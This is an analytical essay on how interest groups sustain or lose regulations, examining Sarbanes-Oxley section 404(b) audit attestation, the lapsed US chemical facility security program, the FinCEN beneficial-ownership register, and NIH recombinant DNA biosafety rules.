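Some companies say the cost has kept growing. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB, whose officials replied that their standard had not changed since 2007. They may both be right, since an auditor who fears a bad inspection can do more work under the same standard and charge the client for it.

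Audit fees take up a larger share of small companies' revenue. According to 2006 GAO figures reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. These fees cover the whole audit, and small companies have always paid proportionally more for audits, so section 404(b) accounts for only some of the gap.

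A rule that applies only above a certain size also gives companies a reason to stay small. The threshold was $75 million of "public float", the value of the shares that outside investors hold. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies under the threshold invested less than comparable companies above it, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The effect seems to have faded as compliance became cheaper. In Governance Intelligence's *CII criticizes dropping smaller company ICFR auditor attestations*, an account of a 2019 debate, a researcher said that the costs might have affected small companies' float 15 years earlier but that "there is no evidence of that today".

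### The exemptions

Companies above the threshold have had to comply since 2004, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller ones. Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox* reported that the agency's chairman, Christopher Cox, told a House committee that no further delay was necessary because costs were about to fall. More delays followed. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which in most respects tightened financial regulation, permanently exempted the small companies before they had ever been required to obtain an attestation.

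Three organisations had jointly urged the Senate Banking Committee not to exempt them, according to the trade magazine The Accountant. The three were the Center for Audit Quality, which lobbies for audit firms; the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders; and CFA Institute, the professional body of investment analysts. In Yandle's terms, the audit firms are the bootleggers. The investors are unusual Baptists because they have a financial interest in reliable accounts, though they earn no audit fees.

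The alliance continued to oppose exemptions, mostly without success. While House Republicans were working on a higher threshold, the Center and the Council wrote to the committee chairman to oppose it. The threshold stayed at $75 million, but the JOBS Act of 2012 exempted newly listed "emerging growth companies" for up to five years. A company now qualifies with annual revenue of up to $1.235 billion.

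The alliance did better in 2017 and 2018. In 2017 a House bill, the Financial CHOICE Act, would have exempted more companies, including some with low revenues. The same three organisations jointly wrote against it (*Investors and Center for Audit Quality Want to Preserve SOX Sec. 404(b)*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). The House passed the bill, but the Senate never took it up. In 2018 the SEC allowed more companies to publish less information but kept the $75 million threshold for attestation, as the Center and the Council had asked, which left roughly 750 companies under the rule.

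But two years later the SEC exempted companies with a float of up to $700 million if their revenue was below $100 million. This mainly helped biotechnology companies, which can spend years developing a drug before they sell anything. They had lobbied hard for the exemption, telling the SEC they would spend the savings on scientists and clinical trials, and one expected to save about $1 million in 2020. CFA Institute opposed the change, arguing that managers would assess their own controls less carefully once they knew no auditor would challenge them. The Council also opposed it, as did Grant Thornton, a large audit firm but much smaller than any of the Big Four.

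### The 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed the largest exemption so far. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion would need an attestation, and newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for five years. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) notes that the five-year exemption would cover technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. About 1,700 more companies would be exempt under the proposal. They make up 26.7% of all SEC registrants, according to SEC estimates reported in Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The share that still has to comply would fall from about 46% to 19%.

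Investor advocates and some regulators opposed this outright. The association of state securities regulators, NASAA (2026), objected that the number of companies subject to attestation would fall by about 58%. AFREF (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, organised a letter from 49 investors, trade unions and public-interest groups. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt most public companies from rules written for them.

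The audit firms were milder. In July their lobby, the Center for Audit Quality, supported the SEC's aim of cutting unnecessary costs but opposed the five-year exemption for new listings of any size and suggested "more targeted" reforms (*Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). Two months later, in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), it said that the exemptions "may be too broad" and that the one for new listings was "not appropriately tailored". RSM (2026), an audit firm that specialises in mid-sized companies, accepted that the thresholds should rise with inflation. Even NASBA (2026), the association of the state boards that license accountants, which worried about the loss of attestation, suggested cheaper substitutes, such as having inspectors review managers' own assessments at the riskier companies.

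Business groups took the other side. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's biggest business lobby, commended the proposal and wants smaller companies exempted from section 404(b). Large listed companies have not visibly defended the rule, although the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests they might, because it weighs more heavily on small companies.

The proposal is not yet law.

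### When the auditors are the payers

Audit firms make money from Section 404(b), but the PCAOB's other rules cost them money, and on those rules they and investors are no longer allies. In late 2024 the PCAOB approved rules that would have made audit firms publish more about themselves and their work. Investor advocates wanted the information to compare auditors (Ho, *SEC Faces Dueling Requests From Auditors, Investors on PCAOB Rules Increasing Transparency*), but the AICPA asked the SEC to reject the rules. Deloitte, one of the Big Four, complained of "stress in the system" (The Irish Times, *Accounting firms try to block new US disclosure rules about auditors*, 2025), and the AICPA said smaller firms might stop auditing public companies. The PCAOB withdrew the rules a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office.

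The two sides also disagreed about a standard, adopted in 2024, for how audit firms check the quality of their own work. It required the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their systems. The larger firms, which themselves sell outside opinions on other companies' systems, had opposed this, as had their lobby and the Chamber of Commerce (Thomson Reuters, *Audit Firms Back PCAOB QC Standard Delay*). In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping the requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in November the SEC approved an amended standard (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

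The PCAOB has twice come close to disappearing. A small accounting firm in Nevada and a free-market group challenged its constitutionality, and in 2010 the Supreme Court made its members easier to remove but let it continue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if their provisions are really about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, decided that this provision was not, and the Senate dropped it.

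So the regulator survived because of a point of procedure, which is little evidence of how strong its defenders were. Budget bills also don't generate comment letters that would show where each audit firm stood. Since then, the firms have asked for a gentler regulator. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reports that RSM told the PCAOB that inspectors should look at whether auditors used good judgement and not at "documentation formalities", and that many firms support a plan to build inspections around their own quality controls. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

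It will be hard to tell whether a gentler regulator does a worse job. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Insider* (2026) reported that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 13% of the audits they reviewed at the six largest networks in 2025, half the rate of the year before. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become more lenient.

### Fees or protection?

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has accused the accounting profession of pushing rules out of self-interest. This is the regulatory capture reading, although his example in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chair Criticizes Accounting Firms for Pushing Rules Driven by Self-Interest* was climate disclosure, not section 404(b). The SEC had estimated that its climate disclosure rule would raise companies' spending on outside services by up to $907 million a year.

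Auditors also have money at stake in section 404(b). Umesh, citing the Financial Times, says the 2026 proposal puts more than $400 million in fees at risk. That is plausible, because 1,700 companies at GAO's median of $219,000 each comes to about $370 million. RSM expects companies to save less than one might think, because auditors would still have to test many controls before they could trust the accounts. But if companies would save little, auditors would lose little, and the capture explanation would be weaker.

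The loss would also fall harder on mid-sized audit firms than on the Big Four, because the biggest companies, which would keep the requirement, mostly hire the Big Four. RSM warned that other firms might leave the attestation business if too few clients remained to support it, so mid-sized firms have more reason to fight the exemption. The larger firms can also sell other services. KPMG (2026), one of the Big Four, described exemption as an "opportunity" for companies to redesign their control programmes, though it added that some might want to keep the auditor's opinion.

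It is harder to establish whether attestation protects investors. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Ge, Koester and McVay studied small exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies a total of $388 million in audit fees, but some of the companies had poor controls that they did not disclose. The study estimated that failing to fix these problems lowered the companies' later earnings by $719 million, and that investors' not knowing about them delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

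On these figures, the exemption cost more than it saved, but the net cost was smaller than the difference between the two totals. The $935 million overstates the net loss because the people who sold overpriced shares gained what the buyers lost. The $388 million in savings leaves out the staff time that companies also saved. The estimates of harm depend on a statistical guess about which companies were hiding poor controls, because no auditor had checked. They also describe very small companies, so they cannot show what would happen at companies with a float of $1 billion.

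A simpler approach is to compare how often companies have to correct accounts they have already published. According to an SEC analysis that GAO cites, the rate of serious corrections from 2014 to 2016 was 2.5% a year at small exempt companies and 2.7% at the somewhat larger companies that had to comply with section 404(b). It was 4% at exempt emerging growth companies and 1.5% at the largest companies. Opponents of section 404(b) can cite the first two figures, and supporters can cite the last two. Neither comparison isolates the effect of attestation, because emerging growth companies are young and the largest companies have better accounting departments. Errors at exempt companies may also be less likely to be found, which would lower their correction rates.

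Auditors miss most problems even where they look. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, only 34% of the companies whose accounts later proved unreliable had received a warning from their auditor about their controls in that period or the year before. The other 66% had received a clean opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public. The warnings have some value, but it is modest for a service that companies are required to buy, and auditors who depend on the client's fee may be slow to report problems.

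RSM pointed out that corrections in 2025 were close to their lowest level in two decades. This can support either side, since it may mean that companies no longer need the rule or that they behave well because of it.

Investors' support for section 404(b) is better evidence of its value than auditors' support. Pension funds and analysts earn no audit fees, and shareholders ultimately pay for the audits, yet their organisations have defended the requirement for years. This suggests they think it is worth the money, at least at larger companies.

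The audit firms have a clear financial interest in the rule and respectable allies, but together they have at best slowed the growth of the exemptions. The core of the rule has survived, and even the 2026 proposal would keep it for most of the largest companies.

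## Two US security rules that were lost: chemical plants and company ownership reports

Section 404(b) is permanent law, so anyone who wants to weaken it has to act. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US programme to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, would expire unless its supporters got it renewed. It expired even though, in July 2023, those supporters included the regulator, the main chemical companies and all but one of the members of the House of Representatives who voted. A second rule, which required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, had no expiry date, but the Treasury ended it for more than 99.9% of those companies by exempting them.

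### What the chemical programme required

Congress authorised the programme in 2006, after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of September 2001, and it took effect in 2007. Businesses had to tell the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals, such as chlorine. Many of these businesses were not chemical companies, since farm suppliers and drug makers use the same substances. Officials then decided which sites were high-risk. In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals were in this group, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report.

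High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards covering areas such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. The standards set goals, and each company wrote its own security plan for meeting them. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections. A site could leave the programme by becoming less dangerous. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2023* (2023), a Democratic member said the number of high-risk sites had fallen from more than 7,000 to fewer than 3,500. He credited the programme, though a change in how officials classified sites could have contributed.

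One of the standards required companies to check whether people with access to sensitive areas had links to terrorism. Companies could not do this alone, because only the government can search its terrorist watchlist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, began checking names for the riskiest sites in 2015 and for all high-risk sites in 2019.

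### One objection in the Senate

Congress had already renewed the programme four times. On 25 July 2023, two days before it was due to expire, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. The next day Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids days of debate and procedural votes, but a single senator can block it by objecting, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did.

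Paul gave his reasons in a Senate floor speech printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He said he favoured security at chemical plants but thought companies would provide it anyway, to protect their investment and satisfy their insurers. He objected that the responsible committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked and that the programme cost money an indebted government did not have. He also believed it duplicated the work of other agencies. He came close to the theory of raising rivals' costs when he said that big businesses often like regulation because newcomers cannot afford to comply. His example was large banks, which can hire more compliance officers than small ones.

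He offered to let the programme continue if the Senate attached his bill requiring every new proposal to be checked for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because several committees had concerns about that bill, and he did not think a security programme should depend on an unrelated bill. The Senate then finished its work on the annual defence bill and left until September.

Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" when the standards lapsed, Bloomberg Government reported in *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He said companies had had 20 years to secure their sites and would not tear down their fences now.

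### Why companies asked for the rule

Companies rarely campaign for a rule they must pay to follow. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters, Capito, Carper & Lankford Introduce Bipartisan Bill* announced a bill to extend the chemical plant security rule for five years, and ten companies and business groups, including Dow, BASF and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gave statements of support. Whether their support counts in the rule's favour depends on why they gave it.

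The most obvious benefit was access to the watchlist. The head of the chemical distributors' association told Axios that private companies could not vet people against it themselves. Three years later, all three trade associations and six companies that GAO interviewed still named the loss of access as their biggest security problem. Kinnard and Santana reported in the Associated Press article *The US government is eager to restore powers* that companies had been submitting about 300 names a day. Bradley (2023), the Chamber's policy chief, wrote to senators that some 9,000 people had gone unscreened in about a month.

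CISA spent about $500,000 a year on vetting roughly 500,000 people, or about a dollar each. The checks found 13 people on the watchlist, around one in 38,000, and being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks may have deterred others from applying for jobs, and DHS estimates that 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site with high-risk chemicals. The vetting therefore looks like good value, but that does not explain why companies also wanted the other 17 standards, since a voluntary vetting service would have met this need.

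Companies also pointed to money they had already spent, and one congressman spoke of billions of dollars. This resembles the transitional gains trap, except that a fence still keeps people out after the rule requiring it is gone. Its owner loses the assurance that competitors must build one too. Most of the ten supporters also asked for "certainty", meaning they wanted to know what the government would require before they invested more.

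Some companies may have feared what would replace the programme. The American Chemistry Council warned of "a patchwork of federal and state regulations" in its *ACC Statement Regarding Expiration of Essential Chemical Security Program* (2023). A company with plants in many states might well prefer one familiar federal rule to several new ones, even if its first choice would be no rule at all.

Brian Harrell, a former CISA official who had overseen the programme, thought it useful but said the industry "loves this regulation" because the standards never grew stricter, fines were rare and compliance costs never rose, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*.

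What the supporters said partly backs his claim. Six of the ten asked for or praised a "clean" (unchanged) renewal. House Republicans rejected ten Democratic amendments, on matters such as inspector training. They said they feared that any change would cause trouble in the Senate, and a clean bill is indeed the easiest kind to pass.

Harrell thought compliance was cheap, while Paul thought it was expensive enough to keep newcomers out. Both could be right, because a newcomer would have to build fences that an established company already had. Harrell noted that the few companies ever fined were small. A security director at Brenntag, a large distributor, told the Associated Press that his company would keep its measures but that others under financial pressure might not. But the trade associations that wanted the programme represent both small and large companies. The programme also covered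 only 7% of sites, and Paul named no company that it had kept out of the market. Protection from competitors may have been part of the programme's appeal, but the evidence for this is weak.

The programme had rich and respectable supporters, but few people depended on it for income. CISA had about 100 chemical inspectors, and an official of their union told Bloomberg Government he was not sure they would all keep their jobs. Companies employed security managers, but most plants would need them even without the rule.

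### How an expiry date changes the contest

The House vote showed how many members supported the programme, but not how much any of them would give up for it. After Paul objected, the bill could still have passed if Senate leaders had set aside time for an ordinary debate or Peters had accepted the amendment. Neither the leaders nor Peters were willing to do so before the deadline.

Supporters kept trying to bring the programme back. The Chamber wrote to senators in September 2023, and Chemistry World's *US industry leaders repeat calls to reinstate security programme* found supporters still asking six months after the expiry, with little prospect of success. The distributors told 3E, a company that sells information on chemical regulation, that they later worked with a House member on an amendment to the annual defence bill. The programme has still not returned more than three years after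 it lapsed.

Existing rules normally have an advantage because opponents need a majority to repeal them. An expiry date reverses this, since supporters must pass a new bill and opponents only have to delay it. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the chemical programme, so it would hardly have voted to abolish the programme had it been permanent. Procedure decided the outcome, as it did for the audit regulator in 2025, but this time it helped the opponents.

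The programme also did not end because the danger had passed. Its supporters insisted that the threat persisted, and Paul argued that companies would protect themselves without being told to, without trying to show that the threat had fallen. CISA had completed its last documented assessment of risks to the chemical sector in 2015. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether a constituency can protect a rule once experts think the danger is smaller.

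### Did anybody notice?

GAO's 2026 report does not clearly show whether Paul's prediction was right. By June of that year CISA had not assessed the effects of ending the programme, and it no longer had the authority to inspect sites or even find out which were high-risk. GAO wanted to examine the old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a form GAO could review.

Good evidence was also scarce before the lapse. HSToday reported an earlier GAO finding that DHS did not measure how much the security measures reduced a site's vulnerability. The American Chemistry Council cites a DHS figure that sites increased their security measures by almost 60%, but that figure does not measure how many attacks they would stop.

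The best evidence against Paul comes from past inspections. CISA officials told GAO they had found unmonitored alarm systems and incomplete background checks. If some sites fell short even when they faced inspections, self-interest alone probably does not keep every site secure. The officials ran the programme and had reason to think well of it, but the problems they described are specific and believable.

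Companies also noticed that they had lost help from CISA. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025, amid cuts across the federal government. One company told GAO how its former CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters and a railway company when a fire from an illegal campsite reached its plant's fence. CISA still runs a voluntary programme, ChemLock, but has stopped most of its on-site assessments.

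GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting against the watchlist to companies that want it. DHS rejected the idea in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, although its head had pressed Congress in 2023 to restore the whole programme. So the regulator has left the coalition, and many of the staff who knew the companies have gone. The supporters a rule creates may disperse once it ends.

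### A register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act was meant to expose shell companies, which do little or no business of their own and can hide who controls money or property. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). It required companies to report their "beneficial owners" to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which would keep the information for investigators. Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) defines these owners as people who own at least 25% of a business or have "substantial control" over it.

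The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies*. When FinCEN wrote the rule in 2022, it estimated that a first report would cost a company with simple ownership about $85. It expected total costs for all companies of about $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion a year after that.

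Small businesses were able to organise against the Act, even though $85 each should have been too little to organise over on Stigler's reasoning, because they already belonged to associations they had joined for other reasons. The National Small Business Association sued, and in March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled the Act unconstitutional, though the decision protected only the plaintiffs. Other lawsuits led to nationwide injunctions in late 2024 and early 2025. Lawsuits partly solve Olson's collective action problem, because a few plaintiffs can win relief for millions of companies that did nothing. The $85 figure also excludes owners' fear of penalties and dislike of giving the government personal details, which may have angered them more than the cost.

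Anti-corruption campaigners and banks supported the Act. Banks must ask business customers who owns them when they open an account, and the banks hoped a federal register would make this easier. They still have that duty, although Bisanz and colleagues say that FinCEN must now revise it. The Act could have saved banks some work, but their income did not depend on it.

### A compliance industry with little repeat business

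Lawyers, accountants and online filing services sold help with the reports, although companies could file directly with FinCEN for free. Most of this work came only once, because after its first report a company had nothing more to file until its details changed. FinCEN therefore expected costs to fall by three-quarters after the first year. Section 404(b), by contrast, gives auditors work every year. Law and accounting firms also had plenty of other work, so they had less reason to fight for this rule than a business that sold nothing else.

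After the rule ended, Bisanz and colleagues, of the law firm Mayer Brown, told US companies that they didn't need to take any further action. The accounting and advisory firm BDO advised them to document that they were exempt, in *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. That may be sensible caution, but it also shows how compliance work can continue after a rule ends.

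### The exemption and the lawsuit

On 2 March 2025, six weeks after Trump returned to office, the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the requirement against US citizens and companies. Later that month FinCEN exempted every domestic company, leaving only about 20,000 foreign companies covered. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would relieve "millions of law-abiding business owners" of a burden without harming national security.

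The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The Treasury therefore had to judge the value of the reports, but did not have to show that money laundering had declined. It stopped enforcing the rule 14 months after it took effect, and court orders had interrupted part of that time, so investigators had little chance to show what a complete register could do.

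The organised payers did better than the compliance industry, but circumstances favoured them. The lawsuits delayed the rule until a president who favoured deregulation took office, and his Treasury then ended it for domestic companies. His administration might have done the same without the lawsuits. Filing services were new and had little time to build a market, so their failure to save this rule is weak evidence of what an older industry with regular income could do.

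The Treasury's power to grant exemptions without Congress also mattered. Two-thirds of each chamber had voted to override the veto of the bill that contained the Act, yet the Treasury was able to exempt nearly all the companies the Act covered. To reverse that decision, supporters in Congress would have to pass a new law and might have to override another veto.

They are trying the courts instead. On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury in Oregon. Their main argument is that the exemption amounts to repealing the Act, according to the Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). They also say FinCEN skipped required steps and failed to consult other departments properly, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration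 Rule* (2026). These officials want the reports for investigations and earn no filing fees. The plaintiffs include Delaware and Nevada, two states where outsiders often register companies.

By February 2027, FinCEN plans to delete the information it has collected about US owners and companies. The states argue that this would break federal record-keeping rules and could destroy evidence, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If FinCEN deletes the data before the court rules, a victory for the states could restore the duty to report but not the deleted reports. Companies that had already paid to file might then have to pay again.

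## Laboratory biosafety rules and the people who administer them

The American rules on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources) offer a better test than the chemical rules or the ownership register, because the government loosened the DNA rules after experts came to think the danger smaller. The rules date from 1976, and within a few years many scientists believed the original fear had been exaggerated. The government acted partly because people on the safety committees asked it to. The committees still exist, and an occupation has grown up around them.

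### A fear that faded

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA precisely. Some worried that the technique might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that spread a serious disease. This fear rested on conjecture, as Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and proposed matching the safety measures for each experiment to its supposed risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the proposals into its Guidelines in June 1976. These set levels of "containment", meaning the equipment, laboratory design and working habits that stop organisms from escaping. The Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, but other federal agencies adopted them and most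 companies followed them voluntarily.

Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted the Guidelines had lacked advice from experts on infection. Those experts, he wrote, had a better idea of how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, was to cause an epidemic. He thought the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but the revision took until January 1979.

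The delay had several causes. The Guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and officials at NIH's parent department examined the new draft closely. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all of the research, and another plaintiff sued to block a study that would have measured the risk. Fredrickson complained that some campaigners wanted "a more generous tax in procedure" before science could proceed. He was defending his own agency. But if he is right, advocates helped keep rules in place for two years after NIH had decided they were too strict, without support from anyone who profited.

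After that, the rules loosened quickly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | NIH exempted many experiments that it judged harmless and reduced containment for others. |
| January 1980 | It lowered containment for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Many researchers now had to notify only a local committee. |
| November 1980 | It lowered containment again and simplified notification further. |
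| July 1981 | It exempted research with K-12 and a few other host organisms. |

Johnson reports that the last of these changes followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees, who administered the rule and wanted it relaxed. But most committee members in 1981 were probably scientists, who bore the burden of the rules and earned nothing from them, so the letter is weak evidence of how a paid compliance industry would behave.

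### The attempt to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 the scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had written the original rules, came close to agreeing, and in December it published a proposal based on a later version of Baltimore's. But Susan Gottesman, who chaired a working group on the revision, proposed an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for her version.

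So the rule survived a serious attempt to remove its force after the estimated threat had fallen. A compliance industry can hardly have saved it, because the biosafety officers' professional association, now called ABSA International, was founded only in 1984.

The payers may have had their own reasons to keep it. Several states and towns had passed laws on recombinant DNA, and Fredrickson had feared a "Balkanization" of research under different local rules. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* says the federal bills failed partly because the Guidelines were working. So a mild national rule could protect scientists from harsher ones. Chemical companies gave this as one of their reasons for wanting their security programme back. Johnson does not record why the 17 members voted as they did, so this explanation is only plausible.

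### The committees find more to do

Any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must still have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. It must review all the institution's recombinant DNA research that the NIH Guidelines cover, including privately funded projects.

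Most committees also review other hazards, such as the storage of deadly pathogens, although NIH does not require it, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. This is some evidence that institutions find the committees useful, since they could have kept them to the legal minimum. Another explanation is that committees tend to expand their own work. One biosafety professional complained in an ABSA survey of often seeing such "scope creep".

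The national advisory committee also took on a new task. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that the committee's work was winding down by 1982 because recombinant DNA research had proved generally safe. In 1983 it agreed to help work out how to oversee experiments that put DNA into people, and it went on to review individual trials. The new field raised real questions, so the committee was not simply creating work to keep itself going. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that the two agencies were doing the same job, according to Grens, in *The NIH Loosens Grip on Gene Therapy Trials*. NIH ended the national committee's review of individual trials the next year, though local committees still had to approve every trial.

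### Officers on a salary

Biosafety officers advise laboratories, train staff, investigate accidents and prepare the committee's work. ABSA International represents them and awards credentials such as Certified Biological Safety Professional. All nine elected leaders on its letterhead hold at least one.

Biosafety officers are a much weaker constituency than the audit firms that defended section 404(b). University biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professionals, according to *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), an article from a university compliance office and a consultancy in Nevada. They may also have to handle chemical safety, animal research and emergencies. Unlike auditors, they cannot bill for extra work, so an officer who has to process more forms usually works longer for the same salary.

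In September 2025 NIH began to replace the Guidelines, which gave everyone involved a reason to say what they wanted. ABSA International issued a call to action with three templates that members could adapt for comments. NIH received more than two hundred comments before it wrote a draft, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

In its letter, ABSA International (2026) asked for less regulation of some work and more of other work. It proposed that routine low-risk experiments, such as putting a harmless marker gene into a bacterium, should need only registration or a biosafety officer's approval. One or a few committee members could review moderately risky work, an arrangement called delegated review. The full committee would concentrate on the most dangerous or unfamiliar experiments.

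ABSA wanted the rules to cover pathogens that have not been genetically modified. The current Guidelines largely omit these, even though a natural virus can be far more dangerous than a modified laboratory bacterium. ABSA also wanted a single system of risk assessment regardless of who funds the research, and asked for authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that oversee experiments on people and animals.

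The theory would predict the request for funding. The rest is harder to explain as a search for income, although an officer might well want a larger budget, more authority and fewer trivial forms. A wider scope would bring new work, but ABSA also wanted to drop some existing work. One member said their committee's chair thought 75% of what the institution did could go through delegated review or an officer's approval.

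ABSA also passed up an obvious chance to restrict entry to the occupation. It "strongly discourages" any policy that would require advanced degrees or credentials for biosafety officers, whereas Stigler would have expected a professional body to ask the government to make its credentials compulsory. ABSA says that many people cannot obtain the credentials until mid-career, that some cannot afford them and that simple programmes may not need them. It may also have acted out of self-interest, since a requirement could have disqualified some of its members. But the members who run the association already hold credentials and would have gained from a requirement.

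Members disagreed in the survey comments attached to the letter. One wanted compulsory training from an outside body "like ABSA or a federal agency", and dedicated, credentialled safety posts, but that comment got only one "like". The member whose comment was most popular, with 12 likes, wanted committees to have more power and competent staff, but said this might also reduce red tape for low-risk research. Another, whose comment got ten, warned that reducing oversight would leave safety staff powerless, because researchers already paid little attention to basic precautions unless someone could point to the NIH Guidelines. These are small numbers from people who chose to reply, but they suggest that officers value the rules as a source of authority at least as much as a source of work. That authority also serves safety if researchers do ignore advice that has no rule behind it.

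### What other groups told NIH

NIH also met universities, companies and professional groups, and published short summaries of individual participants' comments, which are not the organisations' official positions. At one meeting, campus safety staff suggested that biosafety programmes should receive a percentage of research grants (NIH, 2026), as direct a request for money as any in the consultation. Participants at the same meeting also called for delegated review and for letting committees decide which incidents were important enough to report to NIH.

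According to NIH's summary, biosafety administrators discussed delegated review and letting committees decide more without consulting NIH. Local discretion would save time but reduce outside scrutiny of the committees' work, much as the gentler inspections that audit firms want would reduce scrutiny of theirs.

The proposed wider scope of review would bring in Risk Group 2, a large category of microbes that can cause human disease but seldom a serious one. In Boston, some committee members and biosafety officers told NIH that reviewing all work with these microbes might overburden committees, though they wanted full review for Risk Groups 3 and 4, which contain the more dangerous microbes. Research administrators at the same event thought a wider scope could be burdensome unless NIH also allowed delegated review.

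Universities pay the most, but their leaders seem to have taken little part. One respondent to ABSA's survey noticed that nearly all biosafety professionals were speaking for themselves and not for their institutions. The rules might cost universities too little to fight over, or their leaders might have left the subject to specialists.

Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, was the only campaign group that NIH listed among the organisations it had met. Its representatives wanted legally binding rules for everyone. NIH recorded that they also wanted biosafety committees to have resources similar to those of the other research committees. ABSA asked for almost the same thing two months later.

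The professionals and the advocates pushed in the same direction on money at the same time, which is all that Yandle's theory requires. They differed over who should be in charge. Biosafety Now suggested that NIH could do more to review and approve individual projects, whereas many professionals wanted to consult NIH less. If the two groups form a coalition, it extends to the committees' budget but not to how much independence the committees should have.

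### Firms that sell committee reviews

Gene-therapy trials increasingly take place in small clinics, which seldom have their own biosafety experts, so several companies provide a committee for them. Unlike the salaried officers, these firms earn money from each review, but they draw on the same profession. Daniel Eisenman, who runs biosafety services at one of them, Advarra, holds ABSA's certificate.

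NIH was considering whether all such trials needed a committee's approval. Staff of Sabai Global, another of these companies, warned that reducing the requirement might leave a gap, because the FDA does not oversee biosafety in these trials. According to NIH, they also said that small, inexperienced clinics would benefit from a committee's expertise.

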